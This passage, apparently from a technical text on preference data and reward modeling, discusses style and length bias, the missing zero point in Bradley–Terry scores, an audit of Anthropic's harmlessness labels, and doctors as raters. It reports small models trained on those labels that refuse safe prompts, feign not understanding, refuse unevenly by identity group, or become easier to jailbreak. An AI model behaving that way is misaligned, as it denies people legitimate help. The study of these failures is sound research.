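| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 0.41 |

The ordinary model uses only the last row and puts X ahead by 0.41 in log odds, or about 70 Elo points. In the style-controlled model, the length term is zero when the answers are equally long, so the first row gives the difference in quality, with X behind by 0.20, or about 35 Elo points. The extra 200 words raise X's log odds from −0.20 to 0.85, so $\gamma$ is 1.05 / 2, or about 0.52. Each extra hundred words multiplies X's odds of winning by about 1.7.

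The adjusted quality scores reverse the ranking. But the 45% comes from 400 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the two models could still be equally good. The adjustment does show that X's lead depends on its longer answers.

The method would have failed if X's answers had been 200 words longer every time. Any mixture of better quality and a preference for longer answers would then explain the raters' choices equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind could not separate the two. Singhal and colleagues' groups had a similar weakness when few of them contained answers from both models.

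A developer can add more terms in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists features that a computer can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. Sharma and colleagues' formula has the same structure, with 23 labeled differences and no quality scores. Tone and agreement could therefore become style terms, but someone would have to label them, and any labeling errors would affect the scores.

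### When style is part of the quality

However, longer answers are often better. X's extra 200 words might contain a warning, a worked example or the steps a user needs. Because $\gamma$ includes the effect of everything that tends to come with length, the formula would count the value of a warning as a preference for long answers and lower X's score for being thorough. The same problem arises with headings that make instructions easier to follow and with confidence that the facts justify.

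Some evidence suggests that raters don't like length for its own sake. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Length may have carried real information about what people wanted, although balancing the data also discarded some of it, which could explain part of the drop.

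Correcting for length during training can make a model state more confidence while answering less accurately. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chat model with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long instead of 204, but the model's average stated confidence was 0.84 instead of 0.80, and its accuracy on TriviaQA was 41% instead of 56%. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy. A length penalty can discourage hedging because hedging takes words.

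Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always show whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or gone too far. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out the last two. To find out, the developer has to examine what the retrained model writes and check its accuracy and confidence as well as its length.

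Experiments that change style and quality one at a time can separate their effects, which can't be done from raters' choices alone. *One Bias After Another* used math questions because a correct answer can be lengthened or shortened and remain correct. If raters prefer a padded version, they are rewarding length. If they prefer a longer answer only when the extra words are useful, controlling for length removes real differences in quality. To test rankings, a developer can have experts check the models' answers for errors and see whether the ordinary or the style-controlled scores better predict which model makes fewer errors.

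The two answers about ibuprofen differ in both style and content. To find out why raters choose the friendly one, a developer could rewrite the blunt one to match its warmth and length and include the same stretches and tip about heat, while keeping the warning. If raters now prefer the rewritten answer, they value the warning but had been swayed by style. If they are split evenly, they probably don't understand why the warning matters, and correcting for style won't fix that.

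## What a choice between two answers leaves out

Even if every rater ignored style, made no mistakes and wanted the same thing, their choices would show only which of two answers is better, not whether the better one is good enough to send.

### The missing zero point

Adding the same number to every Bradley–Terry score doesn't change the model's predictions. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the number added can also differ from one prompt to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned scores approach the true ones only up to an added constant, so more data can't determine that constant. Statisticians have to fix it by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores add up to zero, so a score of zero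 is the average of the items compared, however good or bad they are.

Suppose one user asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. Both answers recommend vinegar, but one explains the steps more clearly. Another user asks how to get mold off bathroom tiles. Both answers recommend mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases toxic chlorine gas, but one adds that the user should open a window. In each case, three out of four raters pick the better answer, so the labels are identical and a reward model learns the same score difference of 1.1 from both.

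Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, suggest letting raters reject both answers and giving that option a score of zero. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the number of times raters choose it for each time they reject both. The cleaning questions might come out like this:

| Question | Choose the better answer | Choose the other | Reject both | Score of the better answer | Score of the other |
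|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 72% | 24% | 4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Tiles | 15% | 5% | 80% | −1.7 | −2.8 |

The better answer still leads by 1.1 each time, but now the signs show that both answers about the tiles are unacceptable.

The constant doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt. During RLHF, it raises the reward of every answer equally, so it doesn't change what the chat model learns to write. It matters when a developer has to decide whether to show any of the answers. A system that picks the best of several candidates will send the advice about bleach and an open window if the other candidates are worse.

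Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that continued film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. Average quality improved when the system picked the best of 32 continuations instead of writing one, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. When the system wrote up to two batches of 16 and had to meet a stricter score threshold, that number fell to 63. The simulated choices followed the same formula that the reward model assumed, so real raters might give messier results.

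### What Anthropic's harmlessness labels contain

Anthropic's data seem to contain many pairs like the one about the tiles. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 answers, a random tenth of those that crowdworkers had preferred as harmless. They developed three categories from an initial 400 conversations, then applied them to the sample.

| Category | What the preferred answer does | Share |
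|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Does no harm because the model fails to answer, for example by misunderstanding, repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gives the harmful help requested or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected answer suggests accusing the man of a second killing. Training treats the preferred answer as the harmless one, even though it asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead.

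The auditors labeled the answers themselves, and labeled each one only once. When they checked their consistency on 400 answers, they gave the same label about 70% of the time (kappa 0.50). The totals barely changed, with 162 harmful answers in one set of labels and 170 in the other, although the printed counts for the second set add up to 413, not 400. The overall shares are therefore more reliable than the individual labels, but this check can't show whether all the auditors were too strict. BeaverTails, a dataset that builds on Anthropic's red-teaming data, offers some outside support. Different raters judged whether each of its answers was safe, and Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of the preferred answers were harmful.

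An answer counts as "acceptable" only if it refuses or explains the harm, but some red-teaming prompts weren't harmful. One crowdworker asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, and another asked whether time flows only forward. A plain, good answer to either question has no obvious place in the three categories, so 11.8% may understate the share of good answers.

The auditors also inferred that raters chose harmful answers only because the alternatives were worse, but they labeled only the preferred answers. Given how poorly Anthropic's raters agreed, some raters may have passed over a better answer by mistake. The shares reflect how Anthropic collected the data, too. Most of it came from an early model, in conversations that continued from the more harmful answer. A better model would have given raters better options.

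### What small models learned from the labels

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on the data. These models had little or no earlier safety training, so any new caution would come from the dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimization. They trained one version on only the helpfulness comparisons, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset after removing conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

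They tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. They automatically counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Safe prompts refused: full data | Safe prompts refused: identity terms removed | Unsafe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
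| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The versions trained only on helpfulness refused at most 1.4% of either kind of prompt, so the harmlessness comparisons made the models more cautious. But many of the refusals were really failures to answer. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset responded that it didn't understand the question, with a request to rephrase it. Anthropic's 2022 model had given nearly the same reply to a user who asked what to do if they didn't want to live anymore. In the audit, 44.5% of the preferred answers were failures of this general kind, so the training data may well have encouraged such replies.

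Refusal rates also differed by the group a prompt mentioned. The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts, half of them safe. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned "African American" and 88% of those that mentioned "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The researchers linked this to the data, where terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in red-teaming conversations, while "old" and "young" are more common in helpfulness conversations.

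Removing conversations with identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for nearly all the groups, but it also made every model answer more of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. These percentages don't show how often a current chatbot would refuse, because all three models are very small by current standards and Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at being both helpful and harmless.

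### Strength, ties and reasons

A choice between two answers also doesn't record how much better one is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's follow-up to HelpSteer2, shows how useful that information is. Raters scored both answers, and then three to five raters per pair judged whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other.

According to the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters should choose "slightly better" only if the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If one is correct and the other isn't, they should choose "much better".

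Raters couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences. Disagreements between raters still made the average preference round to zero in 22% of pairs, which the researchers left out of training. Raters could also say that neither answer was valid. The researchers excluded those labels too, although they were the only part of the comparison that measured answers against a fixed standard instead of each other.

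The comparisons picked up differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The researchers then trained reward models on different combinations of the data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the better one is known.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
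| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices, with a larger lead required for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Choices, with more weight on stronger preferences | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then choices | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices with more weight on stronger preferences | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Extending the changes from the final round of training by about half raised the best score to 94.1. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance, but the results suggest that choices add to ratings mainly when they record how much better the chosen answer is.

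A model trained on ratings gives scores from about 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The most accurate model, a combined one, lost this scale. Its scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only in comparison with other answers to the same prompt. RewardBench doesn't measure this loss because it tests only which of two answers scores higher. Wang and colleagues recommend the ratings-trained model for filtering training data, where a developer may need an absolute cutoff.

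Raters also explained their choices in writing, but training on these explanations didn't improve the reward models. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name it scored 90.0. The researchers had only about 6,600 free-form examples, so more structured reasons might work better. People can still use the reasons to check whether a rater noticed the problem that matters.

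Ties can stay in the training data if the formula allows for them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) recommends this, though it had no real human data with ties to test it on. In a common version of the formula,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $\theta$ is at least 1 and a larger value makes ties more likely. If $\theta$ is 2 and the answers have equal scores, each wins a third of the time and they tie in the remaining third. A tie between two excellent answers still looks the same as a tie between two dangerous ones.

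Removing ties can discard much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers using a fixed set of rules and kept only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after removing ties. Under these rules, two fully correct answers would tie, and so would two answers with the same faults.

### Can relative labels teach a model what is acceptable?

Defenders of comparisons can reply that a reward model doesn't need a zero point. If acceptable answers appear in the data and beat the alternatives, they get the highest scores, and RLHF makes the chat model more likely to write them.

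A model may improve without examples better than its own answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model to those from a smaller one. The 3-billion-parameter model was only about as good as the one they were training, yet the trained model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on pairs of answers from much stronger models, with GPT-4o choosing the better answer, gave 63.0.

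A choice between two answers can teach a model which direction is better, but not where to stop. In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two. Before training, the model wrote about six headings per answer. Afterward it wrote 81, making nearly every word a heading. If a model learns to be less harmful in the same way, it could end up refusing almost everything.

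The direction can also be wrong for safety. The model that improved most on the 11 tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 on a set of safety tests, mainly because it became easier to jailbreak. The researchers suspected this happened because the preferred answers came from a model that was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. They did not determine how to choose pairs that improve safety.

The audit suggests that Anthropic's data contain about 5,000 acceptable preferred answers, so the reply could apply. However, a reward model also has to learn that acceptable answers are better than evasive ones. Suppose acceptable and evasive answers each beat harmful answers 90% of the time, but raters never compare them with each other. The Bradley–Terry model then scores both 2.2 above the harmful answers, and the chat model gets no more reward for explaining a refusal than for claiming not to understand.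 *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) makes the general point that what a reward model learns depends on which comparisons are available, as well as on how good the chosen answers are.

Chehbouni and colleagues didn't label the rejected answers, so their results don't show how often raters compared an acceptable answer with an evasive one. In those pairs, the evasive answer could easily have won, because Anthropic asked raters only which answer was more harmful. The helpfulness comparisons discourage evasive answers, but mostly to ordinary requests. The small models' refusals of safe prompts suggest that the models didn't generalize well from those requests to others.

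Those refusals can't be attributed to comparisons alone, though, because the models first learned to imitate the preferred answers. Imitation trains a model to produce the preferred answer even when that answer is poor and the other was just worse. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to imitate weak preferred answers, its average score fell from 63.9 to 56.1, while direct preference optimization on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

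Direct preference optimization can also fail even when the preferred answers are acceptable, because it rewards a wider gap in likelihood between two answers even if both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. When they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented this drop by removing pairs whose two answers the model represented too similarly.

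To check whether a model could learn more than evasion from a dataset, a developer can label both answers in a sample of pairs and count how often raters chose an acceptable answer over an evasive one.

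## Having doctors compare answers

A doctor who reads the two answers about ibuprofen should notice that one of them doesn't account for the warfarin. Several research teams have therefore asked doctors and other health professionals, instead of crowdworkers, to choose between answers. The conclusions such a study can support depend on whose questions it uses, which doctors take part and what the researchers ask them. Doctors also may not choose differently from anyone else.

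### Setting up the study

Four recent studies made these decisions differently. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians type in a question and choose between answers from two unnamed models. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues at Google, 2023), physicians compared answers from the medical model Med-PaLM 2 with answers written by other physicians. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations compared finished work, such as reports and spreadsheets, made by models and by people. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians judged pairs of answers that had already been judged, mostly by ordinary chatbot users.

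| Study | Source of the questions | Raters | What they compared | What they judged | Raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedArena | The raters themselves | 357 clinicians | Two models' answers | Overall preference | 1 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Members of the public | 15 physicians | A model's answer and a physician's | Nine separate qualities | 1 |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same field | Professionals in the same field | A model's work and a person's | Overall preference | 3 |
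| ClinAlign | Chatbot users | 111 physicians | Two models' answers | Overall preference | 3 |

The source of the questions limits what the results apply to. One clinician on MedArena asked, "What is the intubating dose for propofol?" The Med-PaLM 2 study included the question "Can incontinence be cured?" A model that does well on the first kind may not be safe for patients who ask the second. Neither source is likely to produce many questions like the one about warfarin, where a patient mentions a crucial fact in passing. Wu and colleagues told clinicians not to enter protected health information, which kept out complete patient records. Singhal, Tu and colleagues noted that whether a symptom is worrying can depend on the person's medical history, so the best answer may be to ask for more information. Their test had no second turn in which a model could do that.

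Studies also differ in whom they count as an expert. Wu and colleagues verified US clinicians through Doximity, a professional network, or through their national provider numbers, but couldn't verify credentials from other countries. Over 84% of those who specified their credentials were physicians, and the rest included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) built on the comparison method of Bai and colleagues. Seven "medical professionals" compared answers to 212 health questions from people at a university. The seven were one board-certified physician, two residents and four medical students.

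Researchers usually hide who wrote each answer and shuffle the order, but raters may still be able to tell. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. On a sample of 140 questions in the Med-PaLM 2 study, the model's answers had a median length of 794 characters, compared with about 338 for the physicians'. A rater with strong opinions about AI who learned to recognize such differences might vote based on those opinions.

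Raters may need more than two options. MedArena also offered "tie" and "neither", so a clinician could reject both answers. One clinician asked about an image of brain tissue and commented that both models were wrong, one because it had identified the tissue as liver.

### MedArena's ranking

By November 1, 2025, clinicians on MedArena had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. The clinicians came from 106 specialties, most often internal medicine (13%), and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. About a third of their questions were about medical facts or evidence, another third were about treatments and guidelines, and about a fifth were about diagnosing particular cases. In about 20% of the conversations, the clinician exchanged more messages with the models before voting.

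Wu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reported the scores on a scale like Elo's. Newer models have replaced all the ones they ranked, so the ranking is now mainly useful as an example of what this many votes can establish.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,128 | 1,093–1,173 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 1,103 | 1,074–1,138 | 53% |
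| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1,021 | 983–1,064 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,007 | 959–1,056 | 41% |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955–1,040 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939–1,041 | 38% |
| o1 | 981 | 934–1,033 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 952 | 899–1,008 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812–921 | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541–943 | 20% |

The table omits Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 because they had too few votes, although the paper's abstract ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Both were added to the site on April 2, about a month after launch. *MedArena* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, reported more than 1,200 votes by April 23. Over three quarters of the votes therefore came in the first two months, and models added later had little chance to receive any.

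The win rates are surprisingly low. If every vote had a winner, the models would win half of their comparisons on average, but only two of the ten won more than half. This is probably because clinicians often chose "tie" or "neither", and these votes didn't count as a win for either model.

### How many votes a ranking needs

Each vote involves two models, so 1,571 votes provide 3,142 results, or about 262 per model. For a win rate near 50% based on $n$ votes, the 95% margin of error is

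$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} \approx \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 262 votes, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. But 12 models form 66 pairs, and each pair was compared only about 24 times on average, which gives a margin of 20 points. If one model beat another in 14 of those 24 comparisons (58%), its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 78%. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

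The Bradley–Terry model uses indirect evidence as well as direct comparisons. If clinicians rarely compared two models directly, those models' results against the other ten still help to rank them, provided that a single scale of quality describes the clinicians' choices. Even so, the intervals for the third to eighth models all overlap, and so do those for the top two. With a lead of 25 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking should beat GPT-4o about 54% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small from direct comparisons alone, researchers would need about 1,500 votes on that pair, nearly as many as MedArena collected for all 66 pairs.

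These figures may understate the uncertainty because they treat every vote as independent. Most of the clinicians voted only a few times, while a small group voted often and may have had similar tastes or asked similar questions. The results for each specialty are based on even fewer votes. In neurology, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 8 wins in 13 comparisons.

Larger studies are possible. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an early report from the MOOVE project, uses 18,685 choices by 736 clinicians among 13 models. If spread evenly, those choices would give each pair of models about 240 votes, close to the number MedArena had for each model.

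A small number of comparisons can be enough to show which model raters prefer when the difference is large. Mingole and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with versions that first looked up relevant passages in medical textbooks, guidelines and research articles. Their raters preferred the ordinary version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 136 of 140 comparisons, which leaves little doubt about their preference. They also preferred the ordinary version of GPT-4o, by 17 to 9 with one neutral vote, but that difference could easily have been chance.

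### What the clinicians rewarded

Clinicians on MedArena could explain their votes, and did so for 153 (9.7%). Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort the reasons into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity, and a tenth concerned references and current guidelines.

This doesn't show that doctors care more about detail than about accuracy. The comparison is between roughly 50 comments and 30, and the clinicians who left no comment may have had other reasons. When both answers are correct, doctors may choose mainly on detail. Detail can also be medically important. One clinician, for example, praised an answer for covering patients with psoriasis. The reasons also varied with the task. Presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons given for questions about communicating with patients, while depth and detail made up 75% of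 those given for paperwork.

The time clinicians took is more worrying. The median was 55 seconds and the average 2.5 minutes, which Wu and colleagues contrast with the few seconds users typically spend on LM Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena. But the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, or roughly 1,400 words together, which would take most people more than five minutes to read closely. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many probably skimmed. Doctors who skim can miss a drug interaction they would catch in a patient's chart.

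Wu and colleagues also fitted a style-controlled Bradley–Terry model, with terms for length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. Answers were more likely to win if they had more bold text and less likely to win if they had more lists. Longer answers won more often overall, but length had no statistically significant effect once the other terms were in the model. That doesn't rule out a preference for length, since the interval for its effect extended to about half the estimated effect of bold text.

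The researchers concluded that the ranking was stable because the ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96. The gaps between models were less stable. In this analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 257 points without style control and 161 with it, which lowers its expected win rate against Claude from 81% to 72%. It also dropped from first place to third, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Style therefore influenced experts somewhat too, although bold text may also have helped them find the important parts of an answer.

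Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their site measures preference rather than clinical correctness, so persuasive but incorrect answers could win too often.

### Asking nine questions instead of one

A single vote combines everything a doctor likes or dislikes about an answer. Singhal, Tu and colleagues separated these judgments by asking nine questions about each pair. Their raters came from the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The physicians who wrote the competing answers had no time limit, could look things up and were writing for a layperson of average reading ability. Three of the raters had written some of those answers eight to ten weeks earlier, but none of them rated their own answers.

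The physicians compared answers to 1,066 questions, eight of which were excluded because of technical problems. For the last five questions in the table, the physicians chose the worse answer, so a low figure is good.

| Which answer ... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| shows better reading comprehension? | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
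| shows better recall of knowledge? | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning? | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| has more evidence of demographic bias? | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| could cause more severe harm? | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

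With one vote per pair, Med-PaLM 2 would almost certainly have won easily, and the result wouldn't have shown that it included wrong or irrelevant material more often than the physicians did. The raters thought the physicians' answers, which were less than half as long on the 140-question sample, left out important information far more often, which may explain why they favored Med-PaLM 2. A hospital could use the separate ratings to decide what to fix, which it couldn't do with an overall win rate. But the hospital still couldn't tell how often the extra material was wrong and how often it was merely irrelevant, because one question covered both.

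But the nine results aren't independent. One physician answered all the questions about each pair, so a good first impression may have influenced all of their choices. Singhal, Tu and colleagues didn't measure whether another physician would have chosen the same way. They also gave the raters no examples of better and worse answers, and they acknowledged that the length of the model's answers may have helped it.

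Raters thought that the physician's answer could cause more severe harm in 41.8% of pairs and the model's in 6.4%. But when physicians rated answers to the 140 questions one at a time, they saw no potential for harm in about 93% of answers from either source. The two results are compatible because a rater may consider an answer slightly riskier for saying less, even if neither answer is likely to hurt anyone.

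Asking more questions helps only if doctors feel able to answer them. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare anonymous answers from medical models that had been instructed to act as, for example, an emergency physician or a helpful assistant. The clinicians agreed moderately on safety (average kappa 0.43), but they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the quality of the reasoning. The researchers had selected examples on which three AI judges agreed about which role gave the best answer, so these weren't especially close cases. Researchers who ask doctors about reasoning should therefore also record the doctors' confidence, or they may mistake guesses for expert opinion.

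### Comparing whole pieces of work

Medical work also involves documents that take hours to produce. In GDPval, each task requires a finished product and often comes with reference files. The professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience, and others in the same occupation graded the work without knowing who had produced it.

The health care sector has five occupations: registered nurses, nurse practitioners, health services managers, medical secretaries, and supervisors of office staff. Pharmacists appear under retail, and there are no physicians. The public set contains five tasks per occupation, or 25 for the sector. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt, which gives 225 gradings per model in health care. The repeated attempts and gradings make the results for those 25 tasks more reliable, but five tasks still represent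 all of nursing.

Graders took more than an hour per comparison on average, and still disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues reported 70.8% agreement across all occupations. This differs slightly from raw agreement because it gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Agreement also depends on how evenly matched the competitors are. GPT-4o beat the human professionals only 12.5% of the time. Two graders voting at random in those proportions, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time because both would usually pick the human. Agreement was highest for the weaker models.

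Experts rewarded presentation here too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against the human professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for appearance, including formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, with detailed instructions on formatting, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Good formatting matters in a report that colleagues have to use, but a hospital might not want to choose a model to write discharge instructions on that basis.

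The researchers then asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was. These experts rated about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis, and about another 26% unfit for use. In about 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human's. A win rate counts all of these cases equally as losses.

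Such careful expert grading is expensive, so researchers have tried AI judges. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another, and it did worse on strong models from OpenAI. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reused the GDPval tasks to study energy costs, used a Gemini model to compare the work. The model agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, but with so few comparisons the margin of error is about 16 points.

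### Whether expertise changes the choice

None of these studies had laypeople and doctors judge the same pairs. Lyu and colleagues come closest. They started with 103,575 pairs of answers to real prompts from Chatbot Arena and the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. They then used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical pairs. These pairs already had preference labels, which mostly reflected the judgment of general users. Three physicians then judged each pair.

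The physicians matched the earlier labels only 60–64% of the time. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. When three physicians are unanimous, every two of them agree. When they split two to one, only one of the three possible pairings agrees. The chance that any two physicians agree is therefore

$$0.552 + \frac{0.448}{3} \approx 0.70$$

So physicians agreed with one another about 70% of the time and with the users about 62% of the time. With 7,034 pairs, a gap of that size isn't chance. (The reported kappas, 0.42 to 0.51 for two physicians at a time, are slightly higher than the 0.40 that 70% agreement would give with two equally common choices. A third option, such as a tie, could explain this by lowering the agreement expected by chance.)

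Expertise seemed to affect which answer people chose, but less than one might expect. Physicians agreed with one another on 70% of the pairs and with general users on about 62%. Agreement among the physicians was within the range that Anthropic and OpenAI found for raters who weren't doctors, though on different questions and answers.

Under the simple assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's raters, 70% agreement would mean that each physician is right about 82% of the time. Users would have to be right about 69% of the time to match physicians 62% of the time. Lyu and colleagues used the physicians' majority choice as the new label and later as a starting point for rubrics. Under the same assumptions, relabeling would change about a third of the original labels.

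But the users may have judged at least as well as the physicians. Many had asked the questions themselves, while the physicians had to guess what the users wanted. Users may have chosen the clearer answer and physicians the more complete one, and both choices could be reasonable.

A developer could test this by having several laypeople judge the same pairs. If laypeople are judging the same quality as physicians but less accurately, two of them should agree only about 57% of the time, based on the figures above. If they agree about as often as physicians do, they are probably applying a standard of their own, and the developer would have to decide whose standard the model should follow.

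It's also unclear how much of their expertise the physicians had time to use. Lyu and colleagues report 632 hours of physicians' work at $24 an hour. If this covers both the choices and the rubrics, at least three physicians spent just over five minutes in total on each pair. The graders in GDPval spent more than an hour per comparison, although they had much more material to examine.

Doctors with different training may also choose differently. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the Med-PaLM 2 study, used questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service while caring for patients. The model, a generalist and a specialist each answered, and the researchers collected 11 rankings per question from generalist and specialist raters. Both groups of raters preferred the specialist's answer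 to the model's about 60% of the time. But specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while generalists chose each about equally often.

The specialists may have seen faults in the generalists' answers that other generalists missed, or the generalists may have liked answers like those they would have written. This was only a pilot study, but it shows a risk in pooling all doctors' votes. With equal numbers of both groups, the model's answers would have beaten the generalists' about 57% of the time, a rate that doesn't reflect either group's preferences.

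## When comparing helps doctors agree

Comparisons cancel out each doctor's overall strictness or leniency, so they should help doctors agree if that is the main way they differ. They should help much less if the doctors notice different things in the same answer.

### What subtraction cancels

Statisticians often treat a rating as the sum of four parts:

$$x_{ij} = q_j + b_i + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

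Here $x_{ij}$ is doctor $i$'s rating of answer $j$, and $q_j$ is the answer's true quality, defined as the average score a very large number of doctors would give it. The rater offset $b_i$ is the doctor's general leniency or strictness. The case-specific disagreement $d_{ij}$ is how far the doctor's settled view of this particular answer differs from other doctors' views. The error $e_{ij}$ covers slips and passing moods, so it would change if the doctor rated the answer again.

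If the doctor rates answers A and B, the difference between the two ratings is

$$x_{iA} - x_{iB} = (q_A - q_B) + (d_{iA} - d_{iB}) + (e_{iA} - e_{iB})$$

The doctor added the same $b_i$ to both ratings, so it cancels. Nothing else does.

In the table below, two doctors rate two pairs of answers without error. The first pair is the friendly and the blunt answer about ibuprofen. The second pair responds to someone who writes that nothing feels worth doing anymore. One answer starts with a crisis line number, and the other starts by asking what has been happening.

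| Answer | True quality | Doctor 1: offset, case-specific | Doctor 1's rating | Doctor 2: offset, case-specific | Doctor 2's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen: friendly, no warning | 2 | +1, 0 | 3 | −1, 0 | 1 |
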